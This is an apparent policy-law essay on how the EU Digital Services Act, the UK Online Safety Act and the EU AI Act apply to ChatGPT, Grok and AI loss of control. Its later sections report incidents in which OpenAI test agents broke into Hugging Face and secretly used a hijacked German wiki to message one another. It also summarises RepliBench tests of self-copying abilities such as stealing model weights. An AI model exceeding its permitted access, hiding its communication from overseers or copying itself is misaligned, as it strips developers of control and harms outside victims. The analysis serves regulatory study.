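The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 protected three kinds of intermediaries, companies that handle information supplied by other people. A "mere conduit", such as a telephone network, transmits the information. A caching service keeps temporary copies to speed up delivery, and a hosting service stores information at a user's request. A host wasn't liable for illegal material it didn't know about, as long as it removed the material quickly after finding out. Kenneth Zeran had argued for roughly this rule in his case against AOL, and lost. The directive also stopped governments from requiring companies to monitor everything their users posted, but it didn't appoint an authority to supervise platforms.

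The Digital Services Act (DSA) came into force in November 2022. The text published by the Council of the EU keeps the three categories and their liability rules almost unchanged, and excludes any service that is not an intermediary. In a large-scale example of layering, legislators then added duties that increase with a service's size and role. The heaviest duties apply to online platforms, which publish what their users post, and to online search engines, once they average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The Commission's 2020 proposal had reserved this top tier for platforms, and national governments added search engines during the negotiations.

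Under Article 34, a company in the top tier must assess the "systemic risks" of its service. In the DSA the phrase means risks to society from very large platforms and search engines, whereas the EU AI Act uses it for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The DSA's list covers the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate and public security. It also includes gender-based violence and harm to public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. The company must examine how people use the service and how the service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems" are designed. It must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks.

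Article 35 then requires the company to reduce the risks it has found, for instance by changing the service's design, testing and adapting its algorithms, or checking users' ages. The company chooses the measures, but the Commission can later find them inadequate. These duties go well beyond the question of who wrote a post. A platform can breach them by ignoring how an endless feed affects teenagers. American plaintiffs had to use product liability law to bring that complaint.

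### The definition of a search engine

ChatGPT could not search the web when OpenAI launched it, two weeks after the DSA came into force. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), once OpenAI had added web search, both the company and the Commission treated ChatGPT as subject to the DSA's general rules for search engines from 2024. Vermeulen and Lemoine work for AWO, a Brussels consultancy, and had argued for using the search-engine category since 2023.

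In October 2025 OpenAI reported an average of 120.4 million monthly search users in the EU, far above the threshold for designation. Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commission's spokesman was still describing language models as a "case-by-case" question. The Commission made the designation ten months after OpenAI's report, when the figure was 159.1 million. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that only two services were already in the search category, Google Search with 364 million declared users and Microsoft's Bing with 119 million. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer average of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026.

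Article 3(j) of the DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" on any subject and returns results "in any format". A 2016 EU cybersecurity directive had defined a search engine more narrowly, as a service that "returns links". Legislators used the wider wording in a 2019 law on how platforms treat business customers, and the DSA's drafters kept it. This wording easily covers a chatbot that reads several websites and writes a summary, because the summary is a result in some format. Under the 2016 definition, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that its chatbot is not a search engine.

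Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues that the definition should be read by function, because people now ask ChatGPT what they used to ask Google. On this view, a law about risks to society should apply according to how people use a service, not how its results page looks. The article also argues that the Commission had already put substance above form in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million and had to decide who counted as the service's provider.

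The essay is less convincing on whether ChatGPT is an intermediary at all. It argues that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' feedback, but nearly every website with user accounts stores something similar. A simpler argument is that the DSA calls search engines intermediaries, presumably because they pass on information that other people have published. ChatGPT does this when it searches the web, but it is much harder to identify anything it passes on when it answers from its training alone.

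The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* does not address this difficulty. It explains in two sentences that ChatGPT responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

### A hybrid service

The 159.1 million people counted in the designation use ChatGPT's search features. Vermeulen and Lemoine call them only a portion of its European users, and point out that ChatGPT conversations don't always involve the web. Hoeijmakers (2026), in *Europe Has Decided ChatGPT Is a Search Engine*, writes that he uses ChatGPT every day to think, write and organise information, but not to search. He sees it mainly as a private place to work, which the search label describes badly.

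The Commission has dealt with mixed services before. It designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging. In January 2026 it designated WhatsApp because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to followers, but left out private messages. The EU's General Court approved a similar approach in 2025 in a case about Zalando, an online clothes shop that sells its own stock alongside other sellers' goods. The court held that the outside sellers made Zalando a platform, and it let the Commission count all 83 million of the shop's users because Zalando could not tell which had seen the other sellers' listings.

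These precedents suggest that a single function can place a service in the top tier, but they give less guidance on how far the duties then extend. A WhatsApp user can see whether she is reading a channel or a private message, whereas ChatGPT can use web search for one answer and not for the next in the same conversation. A legal boundary between search and chat would therefore have to divide individual conversations, and according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the Commission's decision does not appear to draw one.

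### OpenAI's duties and the model behind ChatGPT

OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Besides assessing and reducing risks, it must pay for an independent audit every year and set up a compliance department with direct access to senior management. It began showing advertisements in Europe in August 2026 and must keep a public archive of them. It must also give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right of access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. The Commission can fine OpenAI up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

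Whether these duties apply to the model behind ChatGPT depends mainly on the words "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a related system in its own right. Even if it doesn't, they argue, an assessment of the search service would have to cover the model, because the model's training and design affect which sources it selects and how reliable its answers are. The text of the DSA supports their argument. Article 35 lists testing and adapting algorithms as possible measures, and the Commission can order a company to provide access to its algorithms and explain them.

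The duties probably cover the model, but only as part of ChatGPT and only for the listed risks. The Commission could ask how the model responds to a suicidal teenager or to questions about an election. Because public security is on the list, it could also ask whether ChatGPT's agent features might attack a hospital's computers. It would have little basis for asking about a model that OpenAI uses only in its own research, because the DSA applies to services that companies offer to people in the EU.

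Enforcement is also slow. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024, opened proceedings that October, and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. The Commission can order urgent interim measures, but only where the service's own users face serious damage.

Legislators added a quicker crisis procedure after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. If extraordinary events seriously threaten public security or public health, the Commission can require a very large service to assess whether it is contributing to the threat and to take measures for up to three months. A board of national regulators must first recommend this, and has 48 hours to vote on it. The Commission could use the procedure if agents running through ChatGPT were spreading an attack across Europe, but it could not tell OpenAI which measures to take, because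 the DSA leaves that choice to the company.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

Britain's law grew out of concern about what children saw on social media, especially after the 2017 death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had viewed large amounts of material about suicide and self-harm. The government chose Ofcom, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, to enforce the new rules, partly because it had long handled complaints about harmful content. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT launched, but it did not mention generative AI.

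The UK's Online Safety Act applies to user-to-user services, where people can come across what other users post, and to search services. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* explains that a search service is one that lets people search more than one website or database. Both kinds of service must assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content or that children will encounter harmful content. A separate part of the Act requires services that publish pornography to check that their users are adults.

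Ofcom first explained how the Online Safety Act applied to AI in an open letter in November 2024, after an American teenager's death and reports that users had created chatbots imitating dead British children. A site where people make chatbots and share them with others is a user-to-user service, so the Act covered Character.AI's main product. It applied less clearly to chatbots that talk to one person at a time. A year later, Ofcom admitted that services such as ChatGPT were in a grey area, according to MLex's *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law*.

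Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) then explained that the Act doesn't apply at all to chatbots that let people interact only with the chatbot, don't search multiple websites or databases, and can't generate pornography. The law firm Wiggin notes that some critics thought the Act was already out of date because it didn't mention AI, while Ofcom stressed how much AI content it did cover. Both were partly right, because the Act treats an AI-generated image posted on social media like any other post, but usually doesn't apply if the same person only looks at the image in a chatbot's app.

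ChatGPT's ability to search the web brings less of the service under online safety law in the UK than in the EU. Under the DSA, it triggers a duty to assess the design of the service and its related systems. The UK duties apply to "search content", meaning what people find in or through search results. The illegal-content rules therefore do not cover an answer that ChatGPT writes without searching, even if they covered its previous answer in the same conversation.

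### The Grok images

In the first days of 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexual images of real women and children. Users could ask Grok's account on the social network X to alter a photograph, and it would post the result. Grok is also available through a separate app and website.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later into whether the company had done enough to keep such images from spreading. It had the power to investigate because X is a user-to-user service. In a 3 February update, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because those images reached only the person who had asked for them and Grok had made them without searching the internet. The regulator was considering whether to investigate xAI under the pornography rules instead,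 but these would only have allowed it to demand age checks. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* reports that Ofcom has used the same rules to investigate Novi, a company that offers companion chatbots.

The Grok case is unusually clear evidence that an early framing can limit a regulator. Ofcom was willing to act, ministers wanted it to, and no constitutional rule prevented it. But it lacked the power because Parliament had defined the problem as harmful material passing between users or appearing in search results.

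Data protection law had no such gap. On the day of Ofcom's update, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection authority, opened an investigation into X and xAI. It planned to examine how the companies had both developed and deployed Grok, because making a sexual image of a real person involves that person's data. The European Commission had opened its own investigation on 26 January. It could use the DSA because X was already a designated platform and Grok was one of its features.

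### Proposals to close the gap

British ministers responded partly through criminal law. On 6 February 2026 it became an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The bill that became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also contained an offence of making or supplying AI tools designed to produce images of child sexual abuse. That offence concerns the tool itself, so it can apply before anyone has used it.

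Changing the Online Safety Act has taken longer. In February Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised to extend its illegal-content duties to all chatbot providers, according to Tech Newsday's *The U.K. targets AI chatbots in online safety crackdown* (2026). By September Britain had a new prime minister, and Lisa Nandy, the minister now responsible for digital policy, told the House of Commons about the government's next steps, which she presented as a way to protect children online (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). The next item of business listed that day was a separate debate on artificial superintelligence.

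On 8 December the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to close the gap. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) describes the aim as protecting children and families from illegal content. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that the plans would let Ofcom enforce these rules against image and video generators and coding tools as well as chatbots.

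The proposal keeps the Act's definition of harm and applies it to more products. A coding tool would have to avoid producing illegal material, but its maker would not have to show that an agent built on it stays under control. The original framing explains why the gap existed in February. The government was still asking for views ten months later, a delay that has more to do with a change of prime minister and the ordinary pace of legislation than with the framing.

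### Ofcom and the AI Security Institute

In Britain, the AI Security Institute, not Ofcom, studies loss of control. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its researchers test the most capable models, often before release. *RepliBench* (2025) measured how close AI agents were to being able to copy themselves without permission, by testing abilities such as obtaining money and computing power, stealing a model's weights, and keeping a copy running on a new machine. The best model passed many of the individual tasks but could not yet do everything needed to copy itself.

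The Institute has no statutory powers over AI companies, so it tests models under voluntary agreements. It can't inspect a company's offices, require it to hand over a model, delay a release or impose a fine. Ofcom has most of the powers the Institute lacks. It can legally require companies to provide information and fine them up to 10% of their global revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026). In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a service. But it can use these powers only for the services and harms the Act covers, and its specialists in this area have mainly worked on content and child safety.

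If the Institute found that a model could escape its developer's control, it could warn the company and ministers. It could not pass the case to Ofcom, because Ofcom has no power over that risk either. In the EU, the same Commission department enforces the DSA against the largest services and contains the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, so both kinds of specialist at least work in one organisation.

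The British government has begun to seek stronger powers over AI through cybersecurity law rather than online safety law. In October 2026 it proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly meant to protect essential services such as energy and healthcare from cyberattacks. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the clause would allow the government to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, and presents this as an overreach. The clause would give officials something close to the legal access that the Institute has never had, through a law that treats AI as a cybersecurity problem. The King's Speech of 2024 had promised legislation on the most powerful models, and the use of a cybersecurity bill suggests that ministers found it easier to add to an existing bill than to start one for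 AI.

### Loss of control under the two laws

Both laws apply to services that people use, so they fit a released chatbot that gets out of control better than they fit a model that is still being tested.

| Element | EU Digital Services Act | UK Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Intermediary services, including ChatGPT because it searches the web | User-to-user, search and pornography services |
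| Whom it binds | The provider of the service, not the developer of a model as such | The provider of the service |
| What event triggers it | Offering the service in the EU; for the heaviest duties, 45 million monthly users and a designation | Offering a covered service to people in the UK |
| Which harms count | Listed risks to society; loss of control only if it leads to one of them, such as a threat to public security | Illegal content, and content harmful to children |
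| What the authority can order | Compliance with the duties, access to algorithms, and fines | Compliance with the duties, information, fines and, through a court, blocking |

Neither law would have helped an authority stop the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The Commission had not yet designated ChatGPT, and the prototype behind the attack was not part of ChatGPT or any other service. Like the GDPR, the DSA applies more clearly to the victim than to the company whose agents attacked it, because Hugging Face stores and publishes models that its users upload, which fits the DSA's definitions better than OpenAI's test does. The DSA's interim measures would not have helped either, because they protect a service's users, not outsiders such as Hugging Face.

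British law applies less directly to the problem than EU law does. The agents' message board resembled the services Parliament had in mind when it passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, but no member of the public could use it. The Act's duties also concern what people might see or hear, and a break-in can happen without showing anyone anything.

The DSA would have more effect if OpenAI wanted to put a similar model into ChatGPT after January 2027. The company would have to assess the risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. An honest assessment of a new agent feature would almost certainly have to cover the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission could ask for the assessment and for details of how OpenAI tested the feature, and could fine the company if its safeguards were inadequate. The data protection and product liability rules that apply to ChatGPT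 contain nothing this direct. However, the DSA would have this effect only if OpenAI or the Commission treated loss of control as a matter of public security, and if OpenAI planned to release the model in Europe.

### Two readings of the designation

Supporters of the DSA can cite ChatGPT as proof that an old category can be flexible enough for a new technology. The Commission applied the law, without amendment, to a product that did not exist when legislators wrote it. Vermeulen and Lemoine see this as confirming the DSA's technological neutrality. In *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, the law firm Burges Salmon similarly argues that what a service does matters more than its label. Ten months is also fast compared with the 36 years the EU took to revise its definition of a genetically modified organism.

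On the opposite reading, the Commission could apply the law to ChatGPT only by treating it as a search engine. It counted the people who search with ChatGPT and not the much larger number who chat with it. An equally popular chatbot without web access would probably have stayed out of the top tier, however capable or dangerous its model was. The result also depends on where a company puts its chatbot. A Commission source told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*) that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

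The two readings mostly concern different parts of the law. The DSA was flexible about which services it covers, because it includes the phrase "in any format" and the regulator was willing to use it, but its list of harms did not change. This hardly matters for self-harm, elections or the safety of children, since ChatGPT poses many of the same risks as the services the drafters had in mind, but it matters a great deal for loss of control, which the drafters were not thinking about. The researchers, auditors and officials who have worked with the DSA since 2022 have mostly focused on disinformation, illegal goods and children's safety, and they will probably look for the same problems in ChatGPT.

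The ten-month delay is weaker evidence for either reading than it seems, because the Commission had a real legal question to answer but was also under pressure from Washington. Verfassungsblog describes American visa bans on Europeans involved in regulating technology and American preparations for a trade investigation, and notes that the Commission is a political body as well as the enforcer. The public record does not show how much of the delay was due to legal caution and how much to diplomacy.

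OpenAI must complete its first risk assessment by January 2027, although the public will probably not see the results until after the first audit. The DSA allows the company to discuss agents that escape its control as a threat to public security, but Article 34 does not mention such agents.

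## The EU AI Act: product safety rules extended to general-purpose models

Another EU law, the Artificial Intelligence Act, does deal with AI agents escaping their developer's control, although the European Commission was not thinking of them when it proposed the law in 2021. The Act, in force since 1 August 2024, treats an AI system as a product that a company supplies for a stated use. Legislators added rules to the proposal for models that have no single use, and a 2025 code of practice under those rules lists loss of control as a risk that developers should assess. But most of the Act applies only once a company has released a product or put it to use, so it is uncertain how far the Act covers unreleased models.

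### Why the Commission chose product safety

The EU can pass laws only where its treaties give it the power, and they give it no general power over dangerous technology. The Commission relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows laws that align national rules so that the single market works. It argued that several governments were considering their own AI rules, and that differing rules would stop companies from selling the same system across the EU. Article 114 has limits, and in 2000 the Court of Justice annulled an EU ban on tobacco advertising, partly because much of the ban did nothing to help trade between member states.

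The EU also already had a system for regulating products. Since 1985 it has regulated goods such as toys, lifts and machinery in roughly the same way. The law sets broad safety requirements, and private standards bodies write the technical detail. A manufacturer checks its product against the requirements (conformity assessment) and for some products must bring in an independent inspector. It can then sell the product anywhere in the EU, while national market surveillance authorities test goods on sale and order dangerous ones off the market. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023) describes applying this system to AI as a way to make AI safe "like every other hardware or software". The Commission had also considered voluntary labels and separate rules for each sector, but a general product law could reuse existing authorities, inspectors and procedures.

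The Commission chose to treat AI as a product, most likely because it was convenient to use a system that already worked. Article 114 of the treaty explains why the AI Act uses so much market vocabulary, but it didn't require that choice. The EU adopted the Digital Services Act (DSA) on the same legal basis, and that law has no conformity assessment and no product standards of this kind.

### Intended purpose and placing on the market

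Under the AI Act, the intended purpose of a system largely determines how strict the rules are. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, states that purpose in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The Act bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It classes a system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an independent check, such as many medical devices, or if its purpose is on a list that includes recruitment, education and policing. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so its provider must manage the risks, document the system and make human oversight possible. A provider selling similar software to rank films would have almost no duties.

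The Act starts to apply when a provider first makes a system available in the EU ("placing on the market") or supplies it for first use ("putting into service"). Before then, the Act leaves development mostly to the company. That makes sense for a toaster, which is unlikely to hurt anyone outside the factory before it goes on sale.

A large language model doesn't fit this scheme. One model can screen job applicants, mark essays and write malicious software, and the developer may not know which of these customers want. Under the 2021 proposal, a company that turned such a model into a recruitment tool would have been responsible for complying, though it could not see how the developer had trained the model. A capable model can also do damage before anyone sells it, as the break-in at Hugging Face later showed.

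### Adding models without a purpose

At first, national governments considered leaving general-purpose AI out of the Act. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, proposed that supplying a general-purpose system should not by itself bring a company under the Act. The governments changed course the following year and, after months of negotiation, agreed on rules for general-purpose AI on 6 December 2022. Kretschmer and colleagues attribute these rules to the "ChatGPT frenzy", but ChatGPT had launched only six days before the agreement. Under the Council's version, the high-risk requirements would have applied to any general-purpose system that might serve a high-risk purpose. A provider could avoid them by ruling out all such uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith. The Council had recognised the problem that general-purpose systems posed, but its solution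 still depended on the purpose the provider intended.

ChatGPT had a clearer influence on Parliament, which in June 2023 proposed a separate category of "foundation models", trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Parliament's proposal would have required their developers to reduce reasonably foreseeable risks, whatever the models were for. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that November and preferred codes of conduct. The compromise in December 2023 added a chapter on "general-purpose AI models".

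The core of that chapter is Articles 51 to 55. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the models with adequate cybersecurity, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. In the AI Act, "systemic risk" means large-scale risk from the most capable models, whereas in the DSA it covers societal risks.

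A model falls into this group if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold and change the threshold without a new law. This flexibility is an advantage over the supercomputer limits in American export controls, but the threshold has a similar weakness. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point out that newer training methods and more efficient computing were making it unreliable before it had been properly used.

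The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the advanced capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. It can concern public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Loss of control fits this definition fairly easily, and the Act's preamble mentions both unintended problems of control and models that copy themselves.

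Legislators added rules for general-purpose models to the existing product safety framework, a form of change called layering. They stopped using intended purpose as a criterion for the most capable models, but placing a model on the market still triggers the duties.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Articles 51 to 55 are short, so the Act left the details to a code of practice. The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly a thousand companies, researchers and campaigners took part. One of the experts was Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who had warned publicly about losing control of AI. The Code appeared in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks that signatories must assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It describes loss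 of control, in essence, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

A signatory to the Code must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and may continue developing, releasing or using the model only if the risk stays within that limit. Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that the Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories must report how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Data protection and online safety law contain no comparable requirements.

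The choice of drafters probably mattered a great deal. Researchers who study dangerous capabilities had a leading role, and their concerns went into the text alongside those of copyright lawyers and consumer groups. But the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55, but it can try to show compliance in its own way. Because the Article doesn't mention loss of control, that company has more room to argue about how seriously it must take the risk.

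### Standards bodies and the Digital Omnibus

The rules for high-risk systems depend on a different group of experts. CEN and CENELEC, associations of national standards bodies, have written technical standards for European products for decades. In 2023 the Commission asked them to turn the Act's requirements into standards. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to have complied with the law. The people who write standards are mainly engineers and company specialists, used to measurable properties such as the strength of a cable. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in a 2021 article on the draft Act that these bodies, with little experience of fundamental rights, would end up making value judgements such as how much bias is acceptable.

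CEN and CENELEC missed their 2025 deadline, and the delay contributed to a change in the law. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which is separate from the disputed GDPR changes in the same package. Its preamble says that late standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected. High-risk systems on the list of sensitive purposes now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

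The Omnibus made intended purpose more important in deciding whether an AI system performs a safety function. A system now qualifies only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system intended only for convenience or efficiency does not qualify, even inside a regulated product.

Legislators took the opposite approach in a new ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. A provider can break it without intending such images if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The scandal over Grok's images had broken only that January, so the EU could quickly regulate a system by its foreseeable behaviour once there was enough political support. Even this ban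 applies to providers only when they place a system on the market or put it into service.

The rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, warned its members not to mistake the Omnibus for a general slowdown, because the AI Office's full powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. By the end of that year, the Office could enforce a chapter that was not in the 2021 proposal, while the high-risk rules at the centre of that proposal would not apply for about another year.

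### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and require the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk. The Commission can restrict sales of the model, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

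The Act's remedies are mostly suited to products. A recall makes sense for a model that customers are using, but does little about one that the company has only used internally. The Act gives the Commission no express power to stop a training run or switch off an internal system. An order to reduce risk might be broad enough to require either, but no one has tested that.

The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems that are, or form part of, a very large platform or search engine. ChatGPT, now designated as a search engine, belongs to both groups. For such services, officials are to start from the DSA risk assessment, so a framework written for platforms will shape their initial review of ChatGPT under the AI Act. They can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

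### ESM3: a dangerous model with a narrow use

The new chapter may have left out some specialised models that could be dangerous. ESM3, made by the American company EvolutionaryScale, works with proteins much as a chatbot works with text. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Biologists can use it to design new proteins. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the model could also help someone design a biological weapon. They divide an attack into seven steps and think ESM3 could make four of them easier. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective and that other researchers think current biological models add little real danger.

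The duties on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models, meaning those that show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 performs several tasks, but all of them involve proteins. The Act's preamble treats a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, as a sign of generality, and even the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion. The Commission's guidelines are narrower. Their criteria are more than 10^23 training operations and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. A model that generates proteins does not meet the second criterion. Yet the annex that guides the Commission in designating models with systemic risk lists biological sequences as a type of input and output, so legislators evidently considered biology.

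Qureshi and colleagues focus their argument about misuse on the smallest version, which is the one anyone can download. That version probably took far less than 10^23 operations to train, so it would fail both tests. They believe that even this version passes the computing test, at about 10^24 operations, but EvolutionaryScale reported that figure for its largest version, which has 98 billion parameters.

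ESM3 is too specialised for the rules on general-purpose models, and the Act's older high-risk rules don't cover it either, because protein design is not on their list of sensitive purposes. The Commission could easily close part of this gap by rewriting the language test, which it set out in non-binding guidelines. The requirement of generality is in the Act itself, so only legislators can remove it, though the Court of Justice could interpret it more broadly.

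### Models that a company keeps for itself

AI companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and Pistillo cites a METR estimate that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average in early 2026. Pistillo, who has analyzed most fully whether the AI Act covers internal use, concludes that the question is still open.

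The argument that the Act covers internal use begins with AI systems, which combine a model with the software and permissions it needs to do useful work. A provider brings a system under the Act by putting it into service, which is defined to include supply "for own use in the Union" and doesn't require an outside customer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reads "putting into service" as covering internal use of models too. That goes beyond the text, because the scope clause, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), mentions putting systems into service but only placing models on the market.

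Pistillo later gets around this difficulty by citing a passage in the preamble, under which a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A company that wants a model to do real work will nearly always build it into a system, so few internal models in regular use would fall outside the Act. He adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would perversely cover simple AI systems that a company uses internally but not the most capable ones.

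Opponents can cite the same preamble, which excludes a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The preamble also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which supports Pistillo's side. Courts can use a preamble to interpret a law's articles, but not to extend them. Own use must also take place "in the Union", so an American company could argue that the Act doesn't cover a model used only by its staff in California. That argument would be weaker if its European staff used the model or its output.

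The Act also contains two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The Act doesn't define scientific research, so it is hard to say whether an AI that helps to build its successor is doing it. Pistillo draws an analogy with the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates scientific research, done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, from research aimed at developing products. By this analogy, training a small deceptive model to study deception would be scientific research, while using AI to make training more efficient would be product development. The analogy is imperfect, as he accepts, because scientific research can also be large in scale, as it is at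 the Large Hadron Collider.

Pistillo makes a reasonable case that the Act covers everyday internal use in Europe, but he thinks it probably doesn't cover testing before a model is in use.

The product framing explains only part of that limit. The 2021 proposal left out most testing because its rules began with release or use. It had no general exemption for research until governments added one in 2022 to protect research and innovation. Legislators knew they could regulate experiments, because the EU's rules on genetically modified organisms had covered field trials and some work inside closed laboratories since 1990.

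### The Hugging Face incident and the German wiki

Lawyers and policy experts disagree about whether the Act covered OpenAI's tests in July 2026. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the German think tank cep, Küsters argues that the break-in probably fell outside the reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempted the test, which was an internal evaluation of an unreleased model. Article 55's duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market.

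The Act may still have applied to part of the incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased prototype. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI had duties as its provider, and the exemption for testing before release would not apply to Sol. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development and use as well as its release, and the Code, which OpenAI has signed, requires risk assessment throughout a model's life.

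The prototype is harder to bring under the Act. OpenAI had arguably put it into service if its European staff were already using it for ordinary work, but nothing public suggests that they were. OpenAI says the prototype mainly drove the attack, so the Act probably covered the less important of the two models. If OpenAI had run the same test with the prototype alone, the whole event would probably have been exempt, though no less dangerous.

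| Element | AI Act rules for models with systemic risk | In the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | The most capable general-purpose models | GPT-5.6 Sol, if on the EU market; the prototype only doubtfully |
| Whom it binds | The provider of the model | OpenAI, even though it is an American company |
| What event triggers it | Placing the model on the EU market, perhaps including internal use in Europe | Testing a released model may count; testing an unreleased one probably doesn't |
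| Which harms count | Large-scale risks, including loss of control under the Code; for incident reports, serious harm | The break-in fits the Code's category of cybersecurity breaches |
| What the authority can order | Documents, tests, risk reduction, withdrawal and fines | Nothing in July; these powers began on 2 August |

A duty to report would not have changed much in this case. The Code gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public within days of finding its own agents in the logs. A duty to assess and contain the agents before the test would have been more useful, but that duty applies least clearly to an unreleased model.

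A second incident came closer to testing the reporting rules. In September 2026, after outside researchers had discovered the activity, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used it for two months to pass messages to one another in roughly 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the company then sent the Commission the first incident report of the new enforcement period. The Commission would not say when it received the report, although the Act requires reports "without undue delay".

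Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which duty the report was meant to satisfy. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable damage, so the incident matches none of the harms for which the Code sets a reporting deadline. OpenAI's filing shows that regulators can receive information about loss of control under the Act even when no serious harm has occurred. OpenAI may have filed out of caution, without accepting that it had to. The Commission had not announced any enforcement step when the report became public.

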